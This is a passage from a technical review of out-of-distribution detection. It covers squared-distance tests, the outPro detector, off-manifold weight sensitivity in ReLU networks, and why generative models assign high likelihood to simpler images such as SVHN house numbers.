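Irrelevant coordinates also make it harder to detect a shift in the relevant ones. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, analyse a test based on squared distance that makes the cost easy to calculate. In its simplest version, the training mean is known and has been subtracted from every input. For $n$ new inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the test computes

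$$F = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} x_i \cdot x_j .$$

The expected value of $F$ is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the new mean and the training mean. Each pair of inputs also contributes random variation from every coordinate, shifted or not. For $p$ independent coordinates with variance 1 and no shift, the standard deviation of $F$ is about $\sqrt{2p}/n$. A shift therefore moves the statistic by about

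$$\frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2p}}$$

standard deviations.

With 100 new inputs and a mean shift of 0.5 in a single coordinate, the numerator is $100 \times 0.25 = 25$. The statistic moves by $25/\sqrt{2000}$, or 0.6 standard deviations, over 1,000 coordinates, and by $25/\sqrt{10}$, or 7.9 standard deviations, over the five relevant ones. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detects the shift only about 14% of the time with 1,000 coordinates but almost always with five. Reaching 7.9 standard deviations with all 1,000 coordinates would require about 1,400 inputs. If the training mean is estimated from only 100 inputs, the statistic moves half as far in both cases.

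A few nuisance directions can weaken a test as much as hundreds if the data spread widely along them. In the general formula, the sum of the squared variances along the data's principal directions replaces $p$. Adding one nuisance coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100, to the five relevant coordinates makes this sum $5 + 10{,}000$. The shift then moves the statistic by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't protect a test if one of the dimensions is a strong nuisance such as lighting.

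Someone who does not know which coordinates are relevant can test each one separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, where the shifted mean is five standard errors from zero, this approach detects the shift about 83% of the time. Separate tests work better when the shift is concentrated in a few coordinates, while a combined test, such as the squared-distance test, works better when it is spread over many. Chen and Qin compared the two approaches in simulations with 1,000 coordinates. When six means shifted and each group had 30 observations, separate tests detected the difference in 84% of runs and the squared-distance test in 41%. When 22 means shifted by the same amount and each group had 10 observations, separate tests detected it in 17% of runs and the squared-distance test in 55%.

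Neither approach distinguishes relevant coordinates from nuisance ones, so both will also flag a harmless change in lighting. Testing only the relevant coordinates avoids flagging such harmless changes and increases power, but it requires a way to find those coordinates. A classifier's internal features are an obvious candidate, but they can discard information about the shift along with the nuisances.

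### A detector built on a model's relevant inputs

Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, propose a detector called outPro, which uses a fitted model to find the relevant inputs. One of their tests is the Friedman regression, a standard artificial problem. Ten inputs vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

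$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_1X_2) + 20(X_3-0.5)^2 + 10X_4 + 5X_5 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1. The inputs $X_6$ to $X_{10}$ have no effect, so here $A$ keeps the first five coordinates and drops the rest. Shifting $X_8$ by any amount leaves the expected outcome unchanged, and raising $X_4$ by 0.1 adds 1 to it. A shift in a relevant input can also have no net effect. Moving $X_3$ from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, leaves its term at 0.8.

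OutPro uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of thresholds, such as $X_4 > 0.9$, that divide the input space into boxes. It then predicts the average training outcome in the box that contains the input. The detector works as follows:

1. Fit a random forest to the training data.
2. Find the relevant inputs. For each box, remove its limits on one input and compare the outcomes in the enlarged box with those in the original. Inputs whose removal changes the outcomes form the relevant set $S$, and each gets a weight $w_s$ for its importance.
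3. For a new input $x$, collect the boxes that contain it, one from each tree.
4. For each of these boxes, remove the limits on one relevant input at a time, and record which training points fall in the enlarged box. Let $n_s$ be the number of times that a given training point appears when the limits on input $s$ are removed. Let $n$ be its total over all the relevant inputs, and let $p_s = n_s/n$. The point's proximity to $x$ is $W = n\sum_{s \in S} p_s(1-p_s)$.
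5. Select the training points with the highest proximity, usually 50 or more.
6. Average the distance from $x$ to these points, using only the relevant inputs. This average is the OOD score.

The proximity formula gives a larger $W$ to points that resemble $x$ in every relevant input. Suppose there are three relevant inputs and only one box. A training point that is in all three enlarged boxes has shares of one third each, so $W = 3 \times 3 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = 2$. A point that is in only two has shares of 0, one half and one half, so $W = 2 \times (\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 1$.

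The last step allows several measures of distance. The default multiplies the differences in the relevant inputs, each raised to the power of its weight. The Manhattan version adds the weighted differences instead.

The score can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the forest's predictions. A box defined by $X_4 > 0.9$ has no upper limit, so it contains $X_4 = 1.5$ as well as $X_4 = 0.95$, and the forest predicts nearly the same outcome for both. If the Friedman formula continues to hold beyond 1, the true outcomes differ by 5.5. The forest's output is constant within each box, so its derivatives there are zero, which would suggest that the shift is harmless. But the distance to the selected training points keeps growing as $X_4$ increases beyond 1, because none of those points has $X_4$ above 1.

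### The Friedman results

Lu and Ishwaran generated 100 datasets of 2,000 points and kept 20% of each for testing. They used a separate model to rank the inputs by importance, then shifted the top tenth (one input if there are ten) up or down by a fixed number of standard deviations. They counted a shifted point as an anomaly only if it fell outside the range from 0 to 1. A point that moves from 0.4 to 0.5 is still ordinary, and no detector should flag it.

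Each input has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a small shift moves few points outside the range, only about six of the 400 test points in each dataset at the smallest shift. The table gives the share of points outside the range at each shift and the rank of selected methods among all 17, which include six versions of outPro. The ranks are based on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the points a detector scores as most unusual are mostly true anomalies.

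| Shift (standard deviations) | Shifted points outside the range | outPro, product distance | Best other method | Mahalanobis distance on all ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4% | 1st | Deep nearest neighbours, 4th | 5th |
| 0.25 | 7% | 1st | Deep nearest neighbours, 4th | 6th |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1st | Deep nearest neighbours, 5th | 8th |
| 1 | 29% | 1st | Gaussian process, 3rd | 9th |
| 2 | 58% | 1st | Gaussian process, 3rd | 9th |

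The deep nearest-neighbour method measures distances in a neural network's feature space. Gaussian process regression estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and this uncertainty increases with distance from the training data. The Manhattan version of outPro came second at every shift. All the methods improved as the shift grew, and the differences between them shrank.

Not every version of outPro had this advantage. At the smallest shift, an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all ten inputs outranked three of the six versions. With so few irrelevant inputs, outPro gains little by ignoring them. Dropping five of ten coordinates improves the squared-distance test above by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$, compared with 14 for dropping 995 of 1,000.

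Five gene-expression datasets, each with between 475 and 881 inputs and at most 240 patients, give a better test of this advantage. Lu and Ishwaran generated three kinds of artificial anomaly in them. When the anomalies broke the usual dependence between inputs, all six versions of outPro outranked every other method. When they extended beyond the observed range of the data, versions of outPro took the first four places. When they stretched values towards the extremes of that range, a version of outPro came first and a different method came second. The product distance, which had come first in every Friedman comparison, was less successful here. Lu and Ishwaran suggest that multiplying many differences amplifies noise.

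These experiments show that outPro is sensitive to changes in important inputs. They provide much less evidence that it does not raise extra alarms when only nuisance inputs change, because every shift involved inputs chosen from near the top of the importance ranking. A direct test would shift $X_6$ to $X_{10}$ and check that the alarm rate stays at the intended 5%.

The method's design gives some reason to expect that it would, because if the relevant set contains exactly the first five inputs, the other five don't enter the distance. But some trees in a forest will split on irrelevant inputs by chance. A shift in $X_8$ can then change which boxes contain the new point, and so which training points the detector compares it with. The effect is probably small, but the experiments don't measure it. The labelling rule would also have to change, since it counts any input, even an irrelevant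 one, as an anomaly if it is outside the range.

### The definition of "functionally OOD"

Lu and Ishwaran target "functionally OOD" inputs. They define an input this way when the relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, differs from the training relation in regions that the model relies on. Their score does not measure this difference.

The score uses no new outcomes, so it cannot detect concept shift. If the coefficient of $X_4$ in the Friedman formula fell from 10 to 2 after training, new inputs would be functionally OOD, but their scores would not change. The forest's predictions would be too high by $8X_4$, or 4 on average.

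The reverse happens in the Friedman experiment, where the shifts change only the inputs. If the formula holds everywhere, $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed and none of the shifted points is functionally OOD. A forest trained on inputs between 0 and 1 can still make large errors at $X_4 = 1.5$, because it has no training data there.

outPro measures how far an input lies from the training data in the coordinates the model uses. This is useful because a model is less reliable where it has little data. But a high score does not show that the prediction changed or is wrong. And because the score depends only on the inputs, a low score does not show that the relation between inputs and outcome still holds.

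### Weights that training leaves alone

In the Friedman data, the irrelevant inputs vary over their full range, so the forest has the evidence it needs to learn that they don't matter. The training data provide no such evidence about off-manifold directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out what happens in those directions for a simple network,

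$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron with a weight vector $w_i$, and the sign of their sum determines which of two classes the model predicts. Training starts from random weights and adjusts only the $w_i$. All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ of the $d$-dimensional input space, and $\ell$ dimensions are orthogonal to $P$.

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error. The derivative of the error with respect to $w_i$ has the form

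$$\sum_j c_{ij}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th training input and $c_{ij}$ is a number that depends on the error for that input and on the neuron's state. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to $w_i$. All those inputs lie in $P$, so the steps do too, and the part of $w_i$ at right angles to $P$ keeps its random initial value.

A pixel that is black in every training image is a small example of the same thing. Its value is always zero, so its weight never affects the training error and stays at its random initial value. The weight also has no effect on the network's output for test images in which the pixel is black, so testing on them cannot expose the problem. If a later camera produces a bright speck there, the network multiplies the pixel's value by that random weight and adds the result to its calculation.

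Melamed and colleagues calculate how sensitive the network is in these directions. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active for an input $x$ in $P$, then with probability close to 1 for large $\ell$, the off-subspace part of the gradient has a length between

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

Suppose that half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are off the subspace. The length is then between 0.47 and 0.95. A small colour image with 3,072 values of size about 1 has a length of about 55. A step of length 1, less than 2% of the image's length, would change the output by roughly 0.5 to 1 if taken in the most sensitive off-subspace direction.

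A large gradient does not guarantee that a small step will change the prediction, because the gradient may change along the way. A second theorem shows that such a step exists, and that a single direction works for every input in the subspace. The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which no network with more than eight neurons can meet when the inputs have 3,072 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof, and they found similar behaviour in deeper networks that the theorem does not cover.

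The theorem is about a carefully chosen direction, which most off-manifold changes don't follow. Random off-subspace noise has to be about $\sqrt{\ell}$ times as long as a change in that direction to have the same effect. In the example above, that is about 53 times, which makes the noise nearly as strong as the image. The danger comes from changes that align with the leftover weights, by chance or by design.

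### Removing the leftover weights

The leftover weights are less of a problem if they start small. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. They then measured how far 200 points had to move before the prediction changed. With smaller initial weights in the first layer, the points had to move further off the subspace, but the distance they had to move within it hardly changed.

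Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has a similar effect. If the step size is $\eta$ and the decay strength is $\lambda$, each step multiplies the off-subspace weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ and doesn't otherwise change them. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, 37% of their initial size remains after 10,000 steps and almost nothing after 100,000. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of shrinkage for deeper networks that don't use the maximum operation.

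Weight decay makes a network insensitive to every direction absent from the training data, whether or not the direction is relevant. This is useful when a new camera adds a speck to the images, but harmful when an image shows a sign of disease that no training image contained, because the sign will not affect the prediction.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the leftover weights are not the main cause of off-manifold sensitivity. If training continues indefinitely, the weights within the subspace keep growing, and the leftover weights, which stay fixed, become negligible in comparison. The sensitivity that Melamed and colleagues describe therefore depends on training stopping after a finite time, as all real training does.

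They propose a more lasting cause. In their model, the data form several clusters. Each cluster varies in only a few directions and has its own small, fixed offset in the remaining ones. For example, if one camera took all the dog pictures and another took all the church pictures, each camera's faulty pixels would be such an offset. Because the offset helps to predict the label, training builds it into the weights. A small change in the same direction can then push the output towards the wrong class.

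Haldar and colleagues prove that as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows, the change needed in any one pixel shrinks towards zero. The total length of the change does not shrink towards zero, and is comparable to or somewhat larger than that of an on-manifold attack. In their simulations, small initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, as their explanation would lead us to expect, because the offsets carry information about the label and training keeps restoring the weights that use them.

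Another experiment used real images, the MNIST digits. Adding a uniform grey border to each digit increases the ambient dimension, from 784 to 1,156 for a three-pixel border, without adding any information. As the borders on the training images got wider, smaller perturbations were enough to change the networks' predictions, until the effect levelled off.

In a second test, networks learned to distinguish dogs from churches in images of 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The images' estimated intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23 and accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the networks for larger images were easier to fool. This result is harder to interpret than the MNIST one because the test limited the change per pixel, so a perturbation at the limit is five times as long at 320 pixels a side as at 64. The MNIST experiment avoids this problem by measuring the perturbation's total length.

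### Learning invariance from variation

A network can learn to ignore a direction if the training data vary along it without any change in the answer. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. The inputs vary randomly in all $d$ directions, but the outcome is a function $g(Ax)$ of only $k$ of them, plus noise. With weight decay and a fresh random input at each step, the first-layer weights converge to the subspace of the $k$ relevant directions, so the network learns to ignore the others.

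Experiments on photographs gave similar results. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared networks before and after training on ImageNet. They altered an image and measured how far its internal representation moved, relative to the distance between the representations of two randomly chosen images. Training made the networks less sensitive to the object's position and to changes in appearance such as brightness, but more sensitive to rotation and shear. They found that the changes the networks became less sensitive to were ones that account for differences between ImageNet pictures of the same class.

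The design of the network mattered less. Bouchacourt and colleagues found slightly more invariance to position in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, even though only the convolutional network applies the same operations at every position in an image, which should help it ignore an object's position.

Developers can also supply the missing variation by adding random noise to every pixel during training, which makes the data vary in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues found that networks trained this way became less sensitive off the manifold than along it. The noise gives the network evidence that small changes off the manifold leave the label unchanged.

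Accuracy on held-out images does not measure how a network responds to a shift in a direction in which those images do not vary. The network may ignore the shift because its weights in that direction are small, or respond to it because of random initial weights or an accidental offset. A detector can therefore safely leave out a nuisance direction only if the model has learned to ignore it. Developers can check this by shifting held-out images in that direction and counting how many predictions change.

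## Generative models that rate simpler images as more likely

Some detectors use a generative model instead of the classifier. The model is trained on the same images, without the labels, to estimate how probable each new input is, and the detector flags the improbable ones. Christopher Bishop proposed the idea in 1994, and later networks made it practical for images. In 2018, two research groups found that it fails on some pairs of datasets that people can easily tell apart.

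### House numbers rated above the training images

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that transforms random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image with the same number of coordinates. Running the network backwards on an image recovers those numbers, and from them the model's probability density at that image, called its likelihood. The paper reports likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of coordinates. A lower figure means a more likely image.

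A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST's images of clothes averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothes and 1.833 on MNIST's digits, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on SVHN's house numbers. The second gap is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 coordinates, or about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gives a typical house number around $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

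Two other types of generative model behaved in the same way. The effect goes in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 model assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same problem. When they used Glow's likelihood to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 0.075, far worse than chance.

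*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. An explanation has to account for both facts.

Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) offer a partial explanation for why generative models can rate simpler images as more likely. If a model's density peaks near the average image, then of two datasets with the same average, the one that varies less lies closer to the peak. The house-number images in SVHN and the photographs in CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN has a lower variance in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If so, fading an image towards grey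 should raise its likelihood, and it did for both datasets. However, the derivation covers only a restricted type of flow and relies on a crude approximation of the density near the average image.

### High density with little probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains the puzzle through intrinsic dimension. Density is probability per unit of volume, and low-dimensional regions have very small volumes, so they can have a very high density and still hold almost no probability.

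They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. Suppose that the training data form a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third. The fitted model puts 99% of its probability there. It puts the remaining 1% on a thread far from the sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 along its length and 0.001 in the other two directions. The density at the centre of each part is its share of the probability divided by $(2\pi)^{3/2}$, or 15.75, times the product of its three standard deviations:

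$$\text{sheet: } \frac{0.99}{15.75 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.001} \approx 63, \qquad \text{thread: } \frac{0.01}{15.75 \times 1 \times 0.001 \times 0.001} \approx 635.$$

The density is about ten times higher on the thread than on the sheet, but only one sample in a hundred comes from the thread, because its volume is a thousand times smaller. The contrast is greater for thinner shapes. With a thickness of 0.000001 and a stray weight of 0.0001, the thread's density is 100 times the sheet's, but only one sample in 10,000 comes from the thread.

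Training does little to remove such a thread. A flow learns by maximising the average log-likelihood of its training images, and putting 1% of its probability in the thread lowers the density at each of those images by 1%. This adds 0.0145 bits to each image's negative log-likelihood, which is about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 photograph.

The example also explains why the problem occurs in only one direction. If the stray region had more dimensions than the training data, a high density there would add up to a large probability, and the model would often generate images from it.

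### Reading the dimension from a trained model

Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat a low local dimension as a warning that a high likelihood may be misleading. Neighbour-counting methods can't estimate the dimension at an OOD image because they need other samples near it and the model generates none there, so the estimate has to come from the network itself.

For a flow $x = f(z)$, where $z$ is the list of random numbers and $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $z$, the log-likelihood is

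$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) - \log\lvert\det J\rvert .$$

The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which the flow stretches or squeezes a tiny ball of noise along perpendicular directions. These factors might be 1, 1 and 0.001 on the sheet, and 1, 0.001 and 0.001 on the thread. The estimated dimension is the number of factors above a cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.01 gives 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. The determinant's size is the product of the factors, so each squeezed direction both lowers the dimension and raises the likelihood. This fits an earlier observation by Nalisnick and colleagues, who split Glow's likelihoods into the two terms of the formula and found that house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term and much higher on the second.

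For a diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues adapted the method of Stanczuk and colleagues, which estimates the dimension from the network's corrections to noisy copies of an image.

Both methods need a cutoff. Kamkari and colleagues set it so that the average dimension over 80 training images matched an estimate from local PCA. For telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, this calibrated cutoff gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 and 0.737 for two fixed cutoffs. Disagreement among dimension estimators matters less here than elsewhere, because the detector uses only the ranking of images by dimension.

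The detector then applies two thresholds:

1. If the likelihood is low, flag the image.
2. If the likelihood is high but the dimension is low, flag it too.
3. If both are high, accept it.

### What the second threshold adds

The table gives the AUROC with likelihood alone and with both thresholds.

| Training images | New images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
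|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement is large for digits and house numbers but modest for celebrity faces. Detection on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, remains close to chance. Neither threshold is enough alone. With the flow, dimension alone scores 0.936 on the house numbers, but only 0.014 when the training and new datasets are swapped.

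These figures are a best case because, for each false-positive rate, the evaluation uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD images, and finding that pair requires having OOD images. A clinic would have to fix both thresholds in advance. It could set each to flag 2.5% of held-back familiar images, which would keep the total false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the AUROCs do not show how many OOD images would then be missed.

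It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on using dimension. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so a detector that flagged high likelihoods would score 0.927 on the digits and 0.937 on the house numbers, about as well as the flow with two thresholds. Dimension clearly contributes more on some other pairs. For a flow trained on EMNIST's handwritten characters and tested on Omniglot, which contains characters from other alphabets, likelihood scores 0.389, or 0.611 in reverse, while the two thresholds score 0.824. But for a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers, reversed likelihood would score 0.913, while the two thresholds score 0.747. Kamkari and colleagues did not compare their rule with a test that flags likelihoods that are either too high or too low.

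### Typical sets and entropy

A two-sided test of this kind follows from the explanation Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019. A list of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers has its highest density when all of them are zero. But almost every such list has a Euclidean length close to $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, because there is far more volume at that distance from the origin than near it. The region where samples fall is called the typical set, and an input can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high for that region.

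One test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of new images with the average over the training images, and flags the batch if the difference is large in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. The test cannot work when the likelihoods of the new and training images coincide, as they did for a Glow model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

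Typicality is a good explanation for flows whose determinant is the same for every image. These flows scale volume by the same factor everywhere, so images of house numbers can get a higher likelihood only by landing nearer the centre of the noise distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers still got a higher likelihood in these flows.

Choi and colleagues also considered this explanation but doubted that it was complete. They trained five models separately and scored each image by its average log-likelihood across the models minus the variance. In simulations with Gaussians, this score was highest at the centre, so it should not have helped if typical sets were the whole problem. But it separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.74 for distance from the sphere of radius 55.4. Choi and colleagues suggest that the separately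 trained models assign different likelihoods to unfamiliar images. However, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the score's performance.

Another explanation, which Kamkari and colleagues attribute to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, is based on entropy. The average log-likelihood of images from a distribution $q$ under a model $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

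where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$ and the last term measures how badly $p$ describes $q$. A simple dataset has a low entropy, which can outweigh a bad fit.

Entropy is in effect the logarithm of the volume that a distribution fills, so this account is close to the geometric one but more general. If the CIFAR-10 model fitted its training data perfectly, the gap of 3,300 bits would mean that images of house numbers fill a volume at least $2^{3300}$ times smaller than CIFAR-10 images do. They could have about 330 fewer dimensions, if the spread in each lost dimension is a thousand times smaller, or the same number of dimensions with a little under half the spread in each. Low dimension could therefore cause the paradox, but the paradox can also arise without it.

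Kamkari and colleagues object that both explanations assume some images belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They find it very plausible that none do. If so, the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at an SVHN house number, and an explanation must address why the model's density there is so high.

### Poor fit and local pixel patterns

One explanation, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued for in 2021, is that the model fits badly. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) had already found the problem much less severe in some flows built from dense networks, which lack Glow's convolutional design, and attributed the problem mainly to optimisation.

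Kamkari and colleagues found evidence against this explanation by testing likelihood on images that the models themselves had generated. These images come from the model's own distribution, so a mismatch between model and training data cannot affect them. Likelihood did even worse on this test. When they compared clothes generated by the Fashion-MNIST flow with real digits, the AUROC was 0.000, meaning that the model rated practically every digit as more likely than practically every generated image. Using the two thresholds raised the AUROC to 0.999.

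This result shows that a better match to the training data would not by itself make likelihood a reliable score. The model may still be wrong about digits. A high density where no clothes exist is an error, and the small volume of that region explains why training doesn't correct it. A good ranking also doesn't prove that a model's densities are right. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that certain energy-based models, another type of generative model, rate these outliers as less likely even though the models' densities away from the training data can be inaccurate.

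Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, provide a likely reason why the errors occur on house numbers in particular, which small volume doesn't explain. They found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in any set of images, and transformations that are not specific to the training images. A smooth patch of wall behind a house number follows those correlations as well as a patch of sky does. Detection improved when they changed the network's layers to favour the content of the image over local detail. Kamkari and colleagues regard this work as complementary to their own.

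*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect model's densities may not identify anomalies reliably, because density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. If a brightness $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere in that range. If a camera records $y = x^2$ instead, the density of $y$ is $1/(2x)$, which is 50 at $x = 0.01$ and 0.5 at $x = 1$. The scenes and their probabilities are the same, but a density threshold can now separate dark scenes from bright ones. Such a change of coordinates would not alter the exact intrinsic dimension, but it might alter an estimate that counts singular values above a cutoff.

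### Corrections for background and complexity

Two well-known remedies keep the likelihood but subtract the part that comes from generic image statistics. Kamkari and colleagues write both as

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x) + \lambda\, m(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction and a low score marks an image as OOD. Ren and colleagues take $m(x)$ to be minus the log-likelihood under a second model. They train it on corrupted copies of the training images, so that it learns background statistics but little about the objects. Serrà and colleagues take $m(x)$ to be the size of the image after compression, in bits. A simple image compresses well, so it gets a smaller addition to its score than a complex one.

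In tests with a flow, Kamkari and colleagues found that values of $\lambda$ that improved detection in one direction worsened it in the other. At its best setting, the compression correction raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.835 for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.987 to 0.771 when the datasets were swapped. The background correction scored about 0.30 in both directions. Kamkari and colleagues used their own implementations, and Ren and colleagues had originally used a different type of generative model, so the low scores may understate how well the background correction can perform.

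The drop in the easy direction is a serious problem for a detector in use, because nobody knows whether the next unfamiliar images will be simpler or more complex than the training set. The background method also needs a sensible way to corrupt the data, and the compression method needs a suitable compressor, which doesn't exist for many kinds of data.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) reproduced the paradox with Glow, then tested a score based not on likelihood but on how strongly an image would change the network's parameters if training continued on it. With this score, models stopped early in training mostly detected OOD images at least as well as fully trained ones, so a detector doesn't need a model that generates convincing pictures. Stopping early would not have fixed plain likelihood, though, because Nalisnick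 and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 model rated images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images throughout training.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) examines the random numbers that a flow recovers from an image. For a familiar image, those 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests whether their values follow that distribution, and another tests for correlations by measuring how uneven their frequency spectrum is. The detector converts both into percentiles among familiar images and uses the higher one. It does not use the determinant, so squeezing cannot hide an unfamiliar image. In tests across CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, the method consistently outperformed likelihood, a typicality test and a method that combines several statistics of the flow.

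Bomatter and colleagues also object that computing a full Jacobian, as Kamkari and colleagues do for flows, takes far too much computation in modern flow models. For diffusion models, *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) estimates dimension with less computation, using the ordinary training error. The network is trained to predict the noise in a slightly noisy image. It can detect noise that points off the manifold, but it can't distinguish noise along the manifold from real variation. Each direction along the manifold therefore adds about one unit to the squared error, and the total approximates the dimension.

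They used this estimate to look for malformed hands in 128 generated pictures, and a high dimension identified the malformed ones better than two other measures did. This is the opposite of the pattern with house numbers, so a detector that flags only low dimensions would miss those hands. The result agrees with the earlier one for radio galaxies, where unusual galaxies had higher estimates. An unusually high or low dimension may therefore be a warning.

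Bomatter and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about all such comparisons. Another detector's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from celebrity faces was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images and 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. In the first case, the detector was probably responding to the blur that enlargement adds, which is often a nuisance.

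### Novelty without reference to a predictor

All these detectors model the data without using any information about the task. A generative model trained on the pictures of the sculpted face would give a new picture the same score whether the task was to recognise the sculpture or to locate the lamp.

Choi and colleagues consider this independence an advantage. They imagine a classifier that solves its task perfectly by looking only at an image's first pixel. It would give confident answers on any images with the same distribution of first pixels as its training images, and a detector built on its features would miss any change in the other pixels. A density model uses the whole image, so it could detect such a change. But if the first pixel determines the correct answer, the change doesn't affect accuracy, and an alarm about it is a false alarm for anyone monitoring accuracy.

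A density model can also miss changes that affect a classifier. Choi and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 photographs upside down and tried to tell them from the originals. Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.506 and their five-model score had 0.504, both close to chance. ODIN, which uses a classifier's confidence, had 0.842. Turning a photograph upside down leaves most correlations between neighbouring pixels intact, but the classifier's outputs evidently changed. The comparison doesn't include the classifier's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the shift was harmful.

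The standard benchmarks don't help much with this question because their OOD images usually belong to none of the training categories. A classifier trained on clothes cannot correctly label a handwritten digit, so the images that are new to it are also the ones it gets wrong. A test of false alarms would need images of familiar objects, changed in a way that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions.

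Novelty can still be a useful warning. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, found that generative detectors did substantially better than classifier-based ones, and that only the generative detectors protected against model failure by flagging OOD recordings. It recommends combining both kinds of detector and testing OOD detection separately from a model's uncertainty about its answers.

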